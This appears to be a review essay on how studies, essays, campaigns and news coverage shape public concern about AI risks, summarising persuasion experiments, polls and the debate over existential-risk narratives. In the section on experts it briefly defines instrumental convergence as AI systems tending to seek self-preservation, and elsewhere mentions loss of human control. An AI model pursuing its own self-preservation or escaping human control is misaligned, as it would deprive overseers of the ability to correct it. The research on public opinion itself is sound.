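# How academic studies shape public awareness of AI threats, compared with essays, advocacy and news coverage

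## The channels compared and what counts as awareness

Public awareness of AI risk is the extent to which people outside the field have heard of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and can name them. Some of these dangers are immediate harms from systems already in use, such as bias, misinformation, fraud and job loss. Others are existential, meaning that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People learn about both kinds from academic studies, essays and books, campaigns and the news. Researchers in political science and communication have started to measure how these channels affect public opinion. One question is whether evidence from a study shifts opinion more than argument alone, which has practical importance for scientists who publish in order to warn.

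### Four channels

The channels differ in what they offer their audience. A study offers data, gathered by a method that others can check. In 2025, for instance, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang published a survey of 2,440 US adults' reactions to forecasts of AI job losses. An essay or book offers argument. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in Time magazine, argued for discussing catastrophic risks and present harms together. A campaign asks its audience to support or do something. The open letter of March 2023, signed by Elon Musk and others, called for a temporary halt to AI development; Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised it. News coverage reports on all of these and on events, and journalists choose what to include and emphasise. In July 2023, the Washington Post ran an article on how elite universities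 such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse".

These channels draw on one another. Brauner and Chan's essay appeared in a news magazine and opened with a joint warning that AI professors had issued that May. Campaigners cite studies, and journalists choose which studies to report and whom to quote.

Few people outside universities read The Journal of Politics, where Menon and Zhang's article appeared, so most who know of it will have learned about it from the news. According to the abstract, which is also reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. A month later, in *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the university's writers said that shorter timelines had made respondents slightly more anxious, but several paragraphs later they said that only the most distant date had significantly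 raised worry. ScienceBlog also published its own account of the study. Someone who read only the university's photo caption would have learned a finding that the abstract contradicts. Any comparison of studies with news therefore has to specify whether it concerns the evidence or the article that reported it.

### The dispute over doomsday talk

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called existential-risk narratives fearmongering and unconstructive, and asked for serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. They also wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

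Others had similar reasons. Mittelstadt and Wachter pointed out that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for years before the famous names spoke up. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* summarises an article by a group of ethicists, led by the bioethicist Nancy Jecker, that puts part of the blame on reporters. It argues that when reporters invite predictions of distant disaster, they draw public attention away from the problems AI is already causing and from its benefits. In The Conversation's *Let’s focus on AI’s tangible risks*, AI professors described AI that surpasses humans at every task as "an even more speculative concept than general AI". If public attention is scarce, that is a reason to direct it to harms that can be documented.

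The philosopher Huw Price answered the editorial, quoting it at some length, in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. He does not argue that an AI catastrophe is likely. Price states the rule in words, but it can also be written as arithmetic. If a harm has probability *p* and size *L*, and the burden of taking it seriously is *c*, then doing so is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. As *L* grows, the probability below which one may ignore the harm shrinks.

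The rule makes the burden of proof lopsided. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms in order to miss few heart attacks, while criminal courts let some guilty people go because they most want to avoid convicting the innocent. Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, lost with its crew of seven in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that might endanger everyone, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude ceiling on acceptable risk. By that standard, someone who wants to set existential risk aside must be extremely sure of being right, and Price sees no sign that Nature's editors had assembled the expertise needed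 to be that sure.

Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI disaster. He replies that risk managers nearly always work with imprecise and contested estimates, and that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either. The second is that the rule would forbid almost anything, provided someone claims a big enough disaster (philosophers call this Pascal's mugging). He concedes the general point but thinks it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities that AI experts give are far from tiny. That reply depends on how reliable the experts' estimates are, and he acknowledges that major figures are on both sides.

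Price's rule seems to count against dismissing the risk outright. It is less clear from the rule how much public attention the risk should get, because *c* includes any attention such talk draws away from bias or fraud, and the editors evidently thought that loss was large. Price thinks regulators must deal with both kinds of risk anyway and that a coordinated approach wastes less. The disagreement is partly about how audiences respond, which researchers can test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, and participants in their experiments worried more about immediate harms than about existential risk.

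### Awareness, concern, salience, support and action

Saying that a warning "raised awareness" could mean any of five things. Awareness in the strict sense is having heard of a risk or being able to name it. Concern is how likely or serious a person judges the risk to be, as measured by a survey question. Salience is how highly the person ranks the issue among everything they think important. Policy support is agreement that government should do something about the risk, and action is what the person then does, such as signing petitions, donating, voting or attending events. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 works on public attitudes to AI, found that researchers use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably.

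People can worry about AI without knowing much about it or ranking it high among the issues facing the country. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of US adults in June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Yet Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay written before that survey, noted that AI was not among Americans' twenty most important issues, although its importance was rising faster than that of any other issue in polling from that January. The ranking may well have changed since.

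Communication researchers call two of the ways coverage affects an audience agenda-setting and framing. In agenda-setting, the amount of coverage affects salience, so an issue in the news every day comes to seem important, whatever the articles say about it. Framing emphasizes one aspect of a subject, such as its risks or its benefits, and mainly affects concern and policy support. A run of cheerful stories about AI could in principle raise salience and lower concern.

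*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measures can differ. In October and November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and randomly assigned them to read one of three short statements by an invented politician, or none. In the comparison group, which read no statement, only 24% knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, while 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The pessimistic statement forecast fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers. Among people who read it, the share who wanted politicians to intervene was 6.7 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, and the share who gave job losses as a reason was 12.1 points higher. Their willingness to sign a petition and their estimate of the chance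 of losing their own job did not differ significantly from the comparison group's.

Stated willingness to act was a poor guide to behaviour. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% did. The researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read, so they know only how each statement affected intentions. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

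Menon and Zhang told three groups that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and told a fourth group nothing. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining. This result differs from that of Battiston and colleagues, but the studies' designs may explain the difference. Battiston and colleagues asked a broad yes-or-no question about intervention straight after a text that promised it, whereas Menon and Zhang asked about particular policies after a text that gave only a forecast. When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, they also found little effect specific to the pessimistic text. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three of their statements, including the optimistic one.

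The same pattern appears in research on climate change. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* describes an experiment in which climate sceptics each read one newspaper article. Their belief in the urgency of climate change rose modestly, by 0.23 standard deviations. An index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, actions and a donation rose by only 0.07, and the change in beliefs accounted for that rise.

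### From publication to opinion

How much a warning changes the opinion of a whole population depends on three quantities:

change in opinion = share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed × share of the effect that lasts

A channel's reach deserves as much attention as its effect on each person reached, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an essay reaches 1% of adults and raises the proportion of its readers who are concerned by 10 points, and half of that increase remains after a few months. National concern rises by 0.05 points. A news item that reaches 40% of adults, with a 1-point effect that fades at the same rate, adds 0.2 points, which is four times as much even though the essay is ten times as persuasive.

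Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand found a real case of this in Facebook content about COVID-19 vaccines. Misleading stories that fact-checkers had not flagged were less persuasive than flagged misinformation, but far more people saw them (MIT Sloan, 2024). The researchers combined the estimated persuasive effect of each headline with its number of views. They estimated that the unflagged stories reduced intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as the flagged misinformation did (MIT Sloan, 2024). *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticizes the whole field on this point, because most researchers measure only the effect per person.

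View counts alone also mislead. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, an analysis of 139 viral news articles on Twitter, starts from the fact that some people who see a story are more likely to believe it than others. The second term of the formula must therefore be the effect on the people who actually see the message, who may be quite unlike the general public. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion raised its median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded from 50% to 70%. An audience that starts at 50% is unusual, and the shift was smaller among those who knew the subject better.

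Researchers know least about the third term, because measuring it requires surveying the same people again. Battiston and colleagues did so about two months later, and 2,991 respondents answered. The groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. With a sample of that size, the researchers would very probably have detected the original effect if it had persisted in full, but they could easily have missed an effect half that size. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the US election and the German government collapsed, which probably weakened the influence of a few paragraphs about automation.

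### What each kind of evidence can show

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be a fluke must come from the texts. This is the best available measure of the second term, and of the third if there is a follow-up. It doesn't measure the first, because the researchers supply the exposure themselves. Battiston and colleagues required respondents to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. People don't read the news under those conditions, so effects in daily life are probably smaller.

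A content analysis gives evidence about exposure by showing what material was available to readers. Researchers collect a body of texts, such as every article on AI in ten newspapers over a year, and use fixed rules to record which risks each text mentions, whom it quotes and whether it cites a study. They need audience figures to learn how many people saw the texts, and an experiment or a survey to learn what those people made of them.

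Case studies follow a single publication from its release through the coverage to what followed. They are good at showing how a finding reaches the public and changes along the way, for example by losing its qualifications between the abstract and the headline. They can't show how public opinion would have developed without the publication. They also suffer from selection bias, because researchers rarely write case studies about papers that no journalist noticed.

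A repeated poll puts the same question to fresh samples year after year, so it records the combined result of every message and event without separating their effects. Polls and other surveys dominate the field. Of the 251 works in their review, Biały and colleagues counted nearly 60% as surveys, 12.4% as survey experiments and 3.2%, or about eight, as analyses of news media. Their search terms favoured titles with words like "public attitudes", so they may have missed some media research. Surveys can also show which answers go together. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), awareness of the European Union's AI rules was associated with interest in AI and active searching for information, while support for regulation was associated with trust and perceived risk. These associations don't show which came first. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which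 reports a US survey of attitudes to AI, concedes that it "can say little about causality and user behavior".

Pew's series shows both the value and the limits of polling. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when chatbots first came into mass use, the March 2023 open letter appeared, and both received heavy news coverage. The poll can't show how much each of these contributed to the 14-point rise. It also doesn't distinguish between the dangers people have in mind, so a respondent who fears extinction and one who fears for an accounting job can both choose "more concerned than excited".

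## Experiments with arguments and essays

Unlike polls, experiments can isolate the effect of a single argument. Many of the experiments on AI risk come from bloggers, advocates and small research groups, and their quality varies. The texts they test consist mainly of reasoning, analogies and imagined scenarios, with little new data. The results give some idea of what argument can do on its own, though the studies were not designed to compare it with research evidence.

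### Four essays and a placebo

In September 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander was writing a persuasive essay about AI risk and wondered whether anyone had already written a better one. He recruited participants through a post on Slate Star Codex, *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), asking especially for people who knew nothing about the subject or thought it was stupid.

The last digit of each participant's date of birth determined which of five texts they read. Four argued that AI could be dangerous: "The AI Revolution" from the website Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's own "Superintelligence FAQ", Lyle Cantor's "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI", and Michael Cohen's "Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence". The fifth was a placebo, an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a computer simulation. Its readers' answers provided a baseline because the essay made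 no argument about AI risk. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of participants were fairly sure who had written their text. About 70% said they had read to the end.

As his main measure, chosen in advance, Alexander had participants rate their overall concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. He reported in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* that the average rating rose by half a point. People who had read one of the four essays ended up significantly more concerned than those who had read the placebo, Carroll. But all five groups finished with averages between 5 and 6, so the gap between any essay and the placebo was less than one point. The four essays did not differ significantly from one another.

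He also asked about the separate beliefs on which the argument rests.

| Question (answers from 1 to 10) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| How likely is it to become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| How likely is it to become superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| How likely is a superintelligent AI to turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
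| How likely is a hostile superintelligence to defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Participants were most doubtful that human-level AI would arrive this century and that it would then become superintelligent within a year. Alexander found this encouraging, because the case for worrying doesn't strictly need either claim. He was more surprised that no essay was noticeably more persuasive on the steps it emphasised. One explanation he offered was that people who became more worried in general then raised their answers to every question. If so, the essays changed people's general attitude more than their view of particular steps in the argument, but he thought the data were too noisy to tell.

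A month later, Alexander (2016), in *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, surveyed the same people again without giving them anything to read. About two-thirds of the effect remained, and all four essay groups were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. Cantor's readers had lost more of their initial increase in concern than the others, which Alexander attributed to noise. Cantor had mentioned in the comments that his essay was only about a fifth as long as the others, so it is possible that longer essays have a more lasting effect. The politician's statement that Battiston and colleagues tested was much shorter than any of these essays, and its effect on demand for government intervention was no longer detectable after two months.

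In the comments, one of Alexander's readers objected that participants could easily tell whether they had received an essay about AI risk, and that some might have raised their answers out of politeness, particularly towards a writer they liked. Alexander replied that several placebo readers had written in, puzzled about what their essay had to do with AI. He had also withheld the opening questions from half the sample, so those people had no earlier number to raise, and their answers followed the same pattern. This addresses the concern that people remembered their first answer and added to it, but someone who wanted to be agreeable could still have picked a 6 instead of a 5.

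Another reader counted 3,627 responses to the first survey and 2,347 to the second. Alexander measured the half-point rise on the first day, so this drop can't explain it. But the drop could make the effect look more durable than it was, if people who had lost interest in AI risk were also less likely to come back. The respondents were also readers of a blog that often discussed AI risk. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate, and 60% said they knew it at least fairly well.

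### Asking for a number, or asking about a change

Eight years later, Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, tried something similar on the American public. Grace's report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes four polls with about 570 participants, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

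In the large poll, 65% gave the same answer twice, 20% went up and 15% went down. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, and the sample's estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. In a group of 500, roughly 100 people would have moved up and 75 down. If each of them had moved up or down at random, a gap at least that wide would occur about once in fifteen tries. The poll therefore gives only weak evidence that the arguments raised anyone's estimate.

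Some of the change in participants' estimates came from how they entered them, not from persuasion. Participants typed a number, dragged a slider or clicked a button for a range, and those with a slider changed their estimates more often, both up and down. Grace attributes this to the difficulty of hitting the same spot twice. Participants with buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because options such as "less than 1%" made a low answer seem respectable.

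Grace and Young also included a control argument. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising participants' estimates of the risk, but third from top for how compelling they found it. Participants may have meant that it was a good argument about music. One person rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Ratings of how convincing a warning is therefore seem to be a poor measure of whether it changed people's beliefs.

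Noah Wilson, who advocates a mass movement for AI safety, got a much larger result by asking a different question. In his pilot study, reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 Americans each read one of four short explainers, spending about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and Wilson concluded that public concern is easy to influence. But he asked participants whether the reading had affected their concern, instead of measuring it before and after, and he offered three ways of saying "more" and one way of saying "less". He had no control group, and 20 of the participants were friends and family.

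The texts were not obviously better than Grace and Young's, so most of the difference between 79% and 20% probably comes from the questions. People who have just read a warning will readily agree that it made them more worried, but far fewer raise their estimate when asked for it twice.

The two studies also differ on which arguments work. In the AI Impacts study, the most persuasive arguments were about ordinary human processes going out of control, such as people misusing powerful tools or change coming too fast. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent, or a second intelligent species, were less persuasive, and an appeal to expert opinion was the least persuasive. In Wilson's pilot, the appeal to experts ranked second out of four, behind a story about gradually losing control, although the differences were not statistically significant. The AI Impacts ranking is also uncertain, because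 500 people were divided among eleven arguments, leaving only about 45 readers for each.

The appeal to expert opinion may have done poorly because, as one commenter noticed, AI Impacts' text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on human extinction. Half the sample had estimates of 11% or more and would have found that number reassuring.

### Experts and newcomers

AI researchers might be harder to persuade, because they have already heard many of the arguments and have their own views on how the technology works. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and around one in eleven worked on AI safety.

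Each participant rated nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading a randomly assigned passage. One passage, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, summarised the fear that AI systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Another came from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in which the technologist Bill Joy warns mostly about technologies other than AI. A third came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. The baseline passage, a WIRED news article about a technique for blocking malicious uses of AI, didn't mention existential risk.

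Experts became slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more likely to say that researchers should be concerned about them, but both changes could have been due to chance. Responses were similar whichever passage people had read, including Aschenbrenner's scenario and the news article. Readers rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, but it didn't shift their views noticeably more than the others did.

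Field takes this as support for the idea that experts hold firm and coherent worldviews, one of AI as a controllable tool and another of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly spread. With two groups of that size, a researcher comparing final answers could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, or roughly one point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading helps somewhat, but the study could easily have missed a shift as small as the one Alexander found. Field also took the final measurement immediately after the reading, so the study can't show whether even the slight movement lasted.

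Some written comments are more informative than the averages. One expert, asked what was wrong with the passage, replied, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Others objected to extrapolating from trends on a graph. In an earlier pilot, Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings on AI safety to 28 machine-learning researchers, who preferred technical texts written for their own field to more philosophical ones. However, the pilot shows what researchers like to read, and AI Impacts' trouble with its music argument is a reason not to treat approval as persuasion.

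Field found that the experts least familiar with the safety literature were also the least concerned, and suspects that scepticism comes partly from ignorance of the arguments. For instance, 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But familiarity with that term had only a weak negative correlation with agreement that the risks are overstated (*r* = −0.23). In 2016 Alexander had found a stronger link between knowing about AI risk and thinking it important, and he gave the opposite explanation, that people who think a subject matters go and read about it. Both explanations could be true. The way to separate them is to give the arguments to people who haven't met them and see whether they become more concerned.

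The Harvard book talk of March 2026 comes closer to that than Field's survey does, because its organisers recorded how much each person already knew. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered surveys both before and after.

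Participants' average estimate of existential risk, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose by six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could move only in large steps. Of the 89 participants, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Most of the upward movement came from people who said they had known relatively little about the subject.

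| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row describes two people out of ten, so it isn't evidence that experts in general become less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate some of the counterarguments, for example that language models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The pattern among everyone else is more solid and easy to explain, because people who have heard an argument before have already adjusted to it. Alexander's results point the same way but less clearly. His participants with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, compared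 with 0.5 for the whole sample, and he couldn't rule out that the difference was noise.

However, the organisers asked about familiarity with the subject only after the talk. Someone who had just heard a surprising argument might well decide that they hadn't known much about the subject beforehand, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The six-point rise includes the effect of the arguments, but also the effect of sitting in a room with the speaker and then answering a question to which everybody knew his answer. The polling was anonymous, which should have reduced this pressure without removing it. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and Kestin and Soares left them out of both averages. If unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the 89 who answered both would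 show a larger rise than the audience as a whole. With a control group, the calculation would be:

effect of the talk = change among people who heard it − change among people who didn't

Kestin and Soares had no control group. They could have created one by randomly choosing some of the people who signed up and sending them to a talk on another subject. Carroll's essay served as the control in Alexander's experiment.

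The audience was self-selected, so even random assignment to a control group would have shown only how the talk affects people who want to attend it. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening hearing why superhuman AI would kill everyone, and their estimates were high before the talk began. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded, their median was 5%. A campaigner who wants to change national opinion mostly needs to reach people who would never have come, and the talk's effect on them would still be unknown.

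### When someone argues back

In their first poll, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Participants often said they found the argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimates. In all, 21 estimates went down, 7 went up and 12 didn't change. If upward and downward moves had been equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur only about once in 80 tries. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates tended to move slightly upward. They think the counterarguments explain the reversal.

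They may well be right, but the comparison is not a true experiment. The two versions went to different people at different times, and the first group was tiny. The counterarguments also came last, with no reply. One commenter suggested answering each one, and guessed that this might cancel the effect of merely seeing that an objection exists.

The reversal nonetheless shows a limitation of one-sided tests, in which readers see only the case for worrying. These tests measure how much an argument changes people's views before they see a counterargument, but not how much of that change remains afterward. Two arguments that are equally persuasive alone could have very different effects once critics respond, as they usually do outside an experiment. To measure the difference, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to read the argument, the counterargument, both or neither, and vary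 the order for those who read both.

In a public debate in June 2023 that gave both sides equal time, two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 92% said they could change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for the sceptics, because the side that gains support wins. However, the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and nobody knows how many people replied. Under those conditions, a three-point change could easily be due to chance. It could also hide the fact that many people switched in both directions.

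In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) wrote that he had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily and admitted he was heavily biased in their favour. He thought their arguments were better but harder to follow, while Mitchell could appeal to familiar ideas, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology. If he is right, an unfamiliar argument loses part of its advantage when an opponent offers a familiar reason to ignore it. However, a commenter who watched the same debate thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, so von Wendt's explanation may reflect his own views as much as the audience's.

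The Harvard audience also heard objections and still became more worried, but Soares was there to answer each one, with no opponent beside him. In Grace and Young's first poll, the objections came last, and in the debate both sides gave closing statements. Whether people hear a reply to a counterargument may matter more than whether they hear the counterargument, but nobody has tested this directly on AI risk.

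The average shifts are small as a share of each scale. Alexander's readers moved by half a point on a scale from 1 to 10, which is between 5% and 6% of the range. The Harvard audience moved by about 6%, and AI Impacts' participants by little more than 1%. The two larger shifts come from people who followed Alexander's blog or chose to attend Soares's talk. A single argument can probably shift a general audience by a few percent at most, if that audience hears only the case for worrying. The only evidence that any of the shift lasts comes from Alexander's readers, after one month. If the audience also hears an opponent's reply, it is uncertain which way opinion will shift.

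## Experiments with news stories and campaign messages

Most people learn about AI risk from headlines, short articles or campaign slogans rather than long essays or talks. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on people more typical of the public than Alexander's blog readers or Soares's audience at Harvard. The results seem to conflict on whether warnings about extinction work, but much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies defined success.

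### Do extinction headlines distract?

Nature's editors and other critics feared that talk of extinction would draw concern away from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, call this the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

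One group saw five headlines about existential risks, each with a few lines of text. A second group saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, or how large its impact would be. Only the June experiment included all three ratings.

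The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1 to 5 scale in February and by 0.25 in June. These increases were 6% to 7% of the scale's range, slightly larger than those from Alexander's essays. On a 1 to 10 scale, also used in June, ratings rose by 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, but the evidence for this rise was weaker (*p* = 0.04 before adjustment and 0.25 after).

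A *p*-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually accept a result when *p* is below 0.05, which means that a test with nothing to find still gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. If all 69 were false and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be:

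1 − 0.95^69 ≈ 0.97

Adjusted *p*-values correct for this by setting a stricter standard when there are many tests. The February and June results on the 1 to 5 scale easily met this standard, but the result on the 1 to 10 scale did not.

To test for distraction, Hoes and Gilardi looked at what the existential headlines did to people's ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | *p* | Adjusted *p* |
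|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | February | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1–10) | May | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May fits the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed the adjusted threshold, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction.

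That is a fair reading of the ratings, but it addresses only part of the critics' complaint, which was also about attention. Participants can rate both bias and extinction 8 out of 10, but newspapers and parliamentary committees have limited space and time, so they have to choose what to cover. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank the risks in the first two experiments, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but they based their published conclusion on the ratings.

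They also acknowledge that the capability question was ambiguous. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" something, so a higher rating could mean that someone thought a catastrophe more probable, or only more conceivable. They therefore added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

### Whole articles

In May 2024, researchers surveyed about 3,000 US adults for an experiment later published in the journal Science Communication. One group read a 426-word mock news article titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All". Another read an article of similar length that covered the same topics but stressed the risks, for instance that students might stop learning to write. The comparison group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

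On scales from 1 to 7, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, or 13% of the range. The article on benefits raised them by only half as much. Support for developing AI further fell by 0.67 points after the article on risks and rose by 0.24 after the one on benefits. The importance people placed on federal regulation rose by 0.21 points after the article on risks and didn't change after the one on benefits. Readers of the article on risks also lost some faith in science's ability to solve problems.

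These effects are larger than those of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, but they may be somewhat inflated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which left 829 and 877 people in the groups that read one. The comparison group had no article to read and included 1,330 people. If the people removed held different views from the rest, the groups were no longer alike. The questions also covered the same topics that the articles had just discussed.

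An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested messages of a single sentence each. According to the Science Communication article, people who read a hopeful "social progress" message supported developing AI more (59%) than people who read an ominous "Pandora's box" message (55%), and support was 58% among people who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The 2024 experiment found a larger effect, probably partly because its texts were longer. But the texts also differed in subject, because the ominous sentence mentioned the end of humanity and the 2024 article dealt mostly with everyday life.

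In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying it "thinks", changes what readers believe about it. It made little or no difference among 718 readers. To check that a single sitting could change anyone's views, they gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. After reading it, those people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing.

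Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

The factor was about 147,000 for the change in views on AI's effect on society and 37 for the change in confidence in testing. The data on fear of losing control over AI were inconclusive in both directions, which is surprising after a packet on catastrophe. The sample of 97 readers may have been too small, or the questions may have affected the result. Hou and colleagues asked about loss of control and safety testing with different items before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so some of any change could reflect the wording. The result on society is more trustworthy because they asked that question in the same form both times.

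### Real news items, trusted outlets and video

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce existential risks, tested unaltered news items in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. In December 2022 it recruited 500 American and Dutch residents for ten surveys of 50 people each. The items included a CNN video, an article from the news site Vox and two from the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing the coverage. They also listed three events that might cause human extinction.

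The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, about five times the rise that AI Impacts measured after its short arguments. However, the Observatory had no control group, and neither did *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

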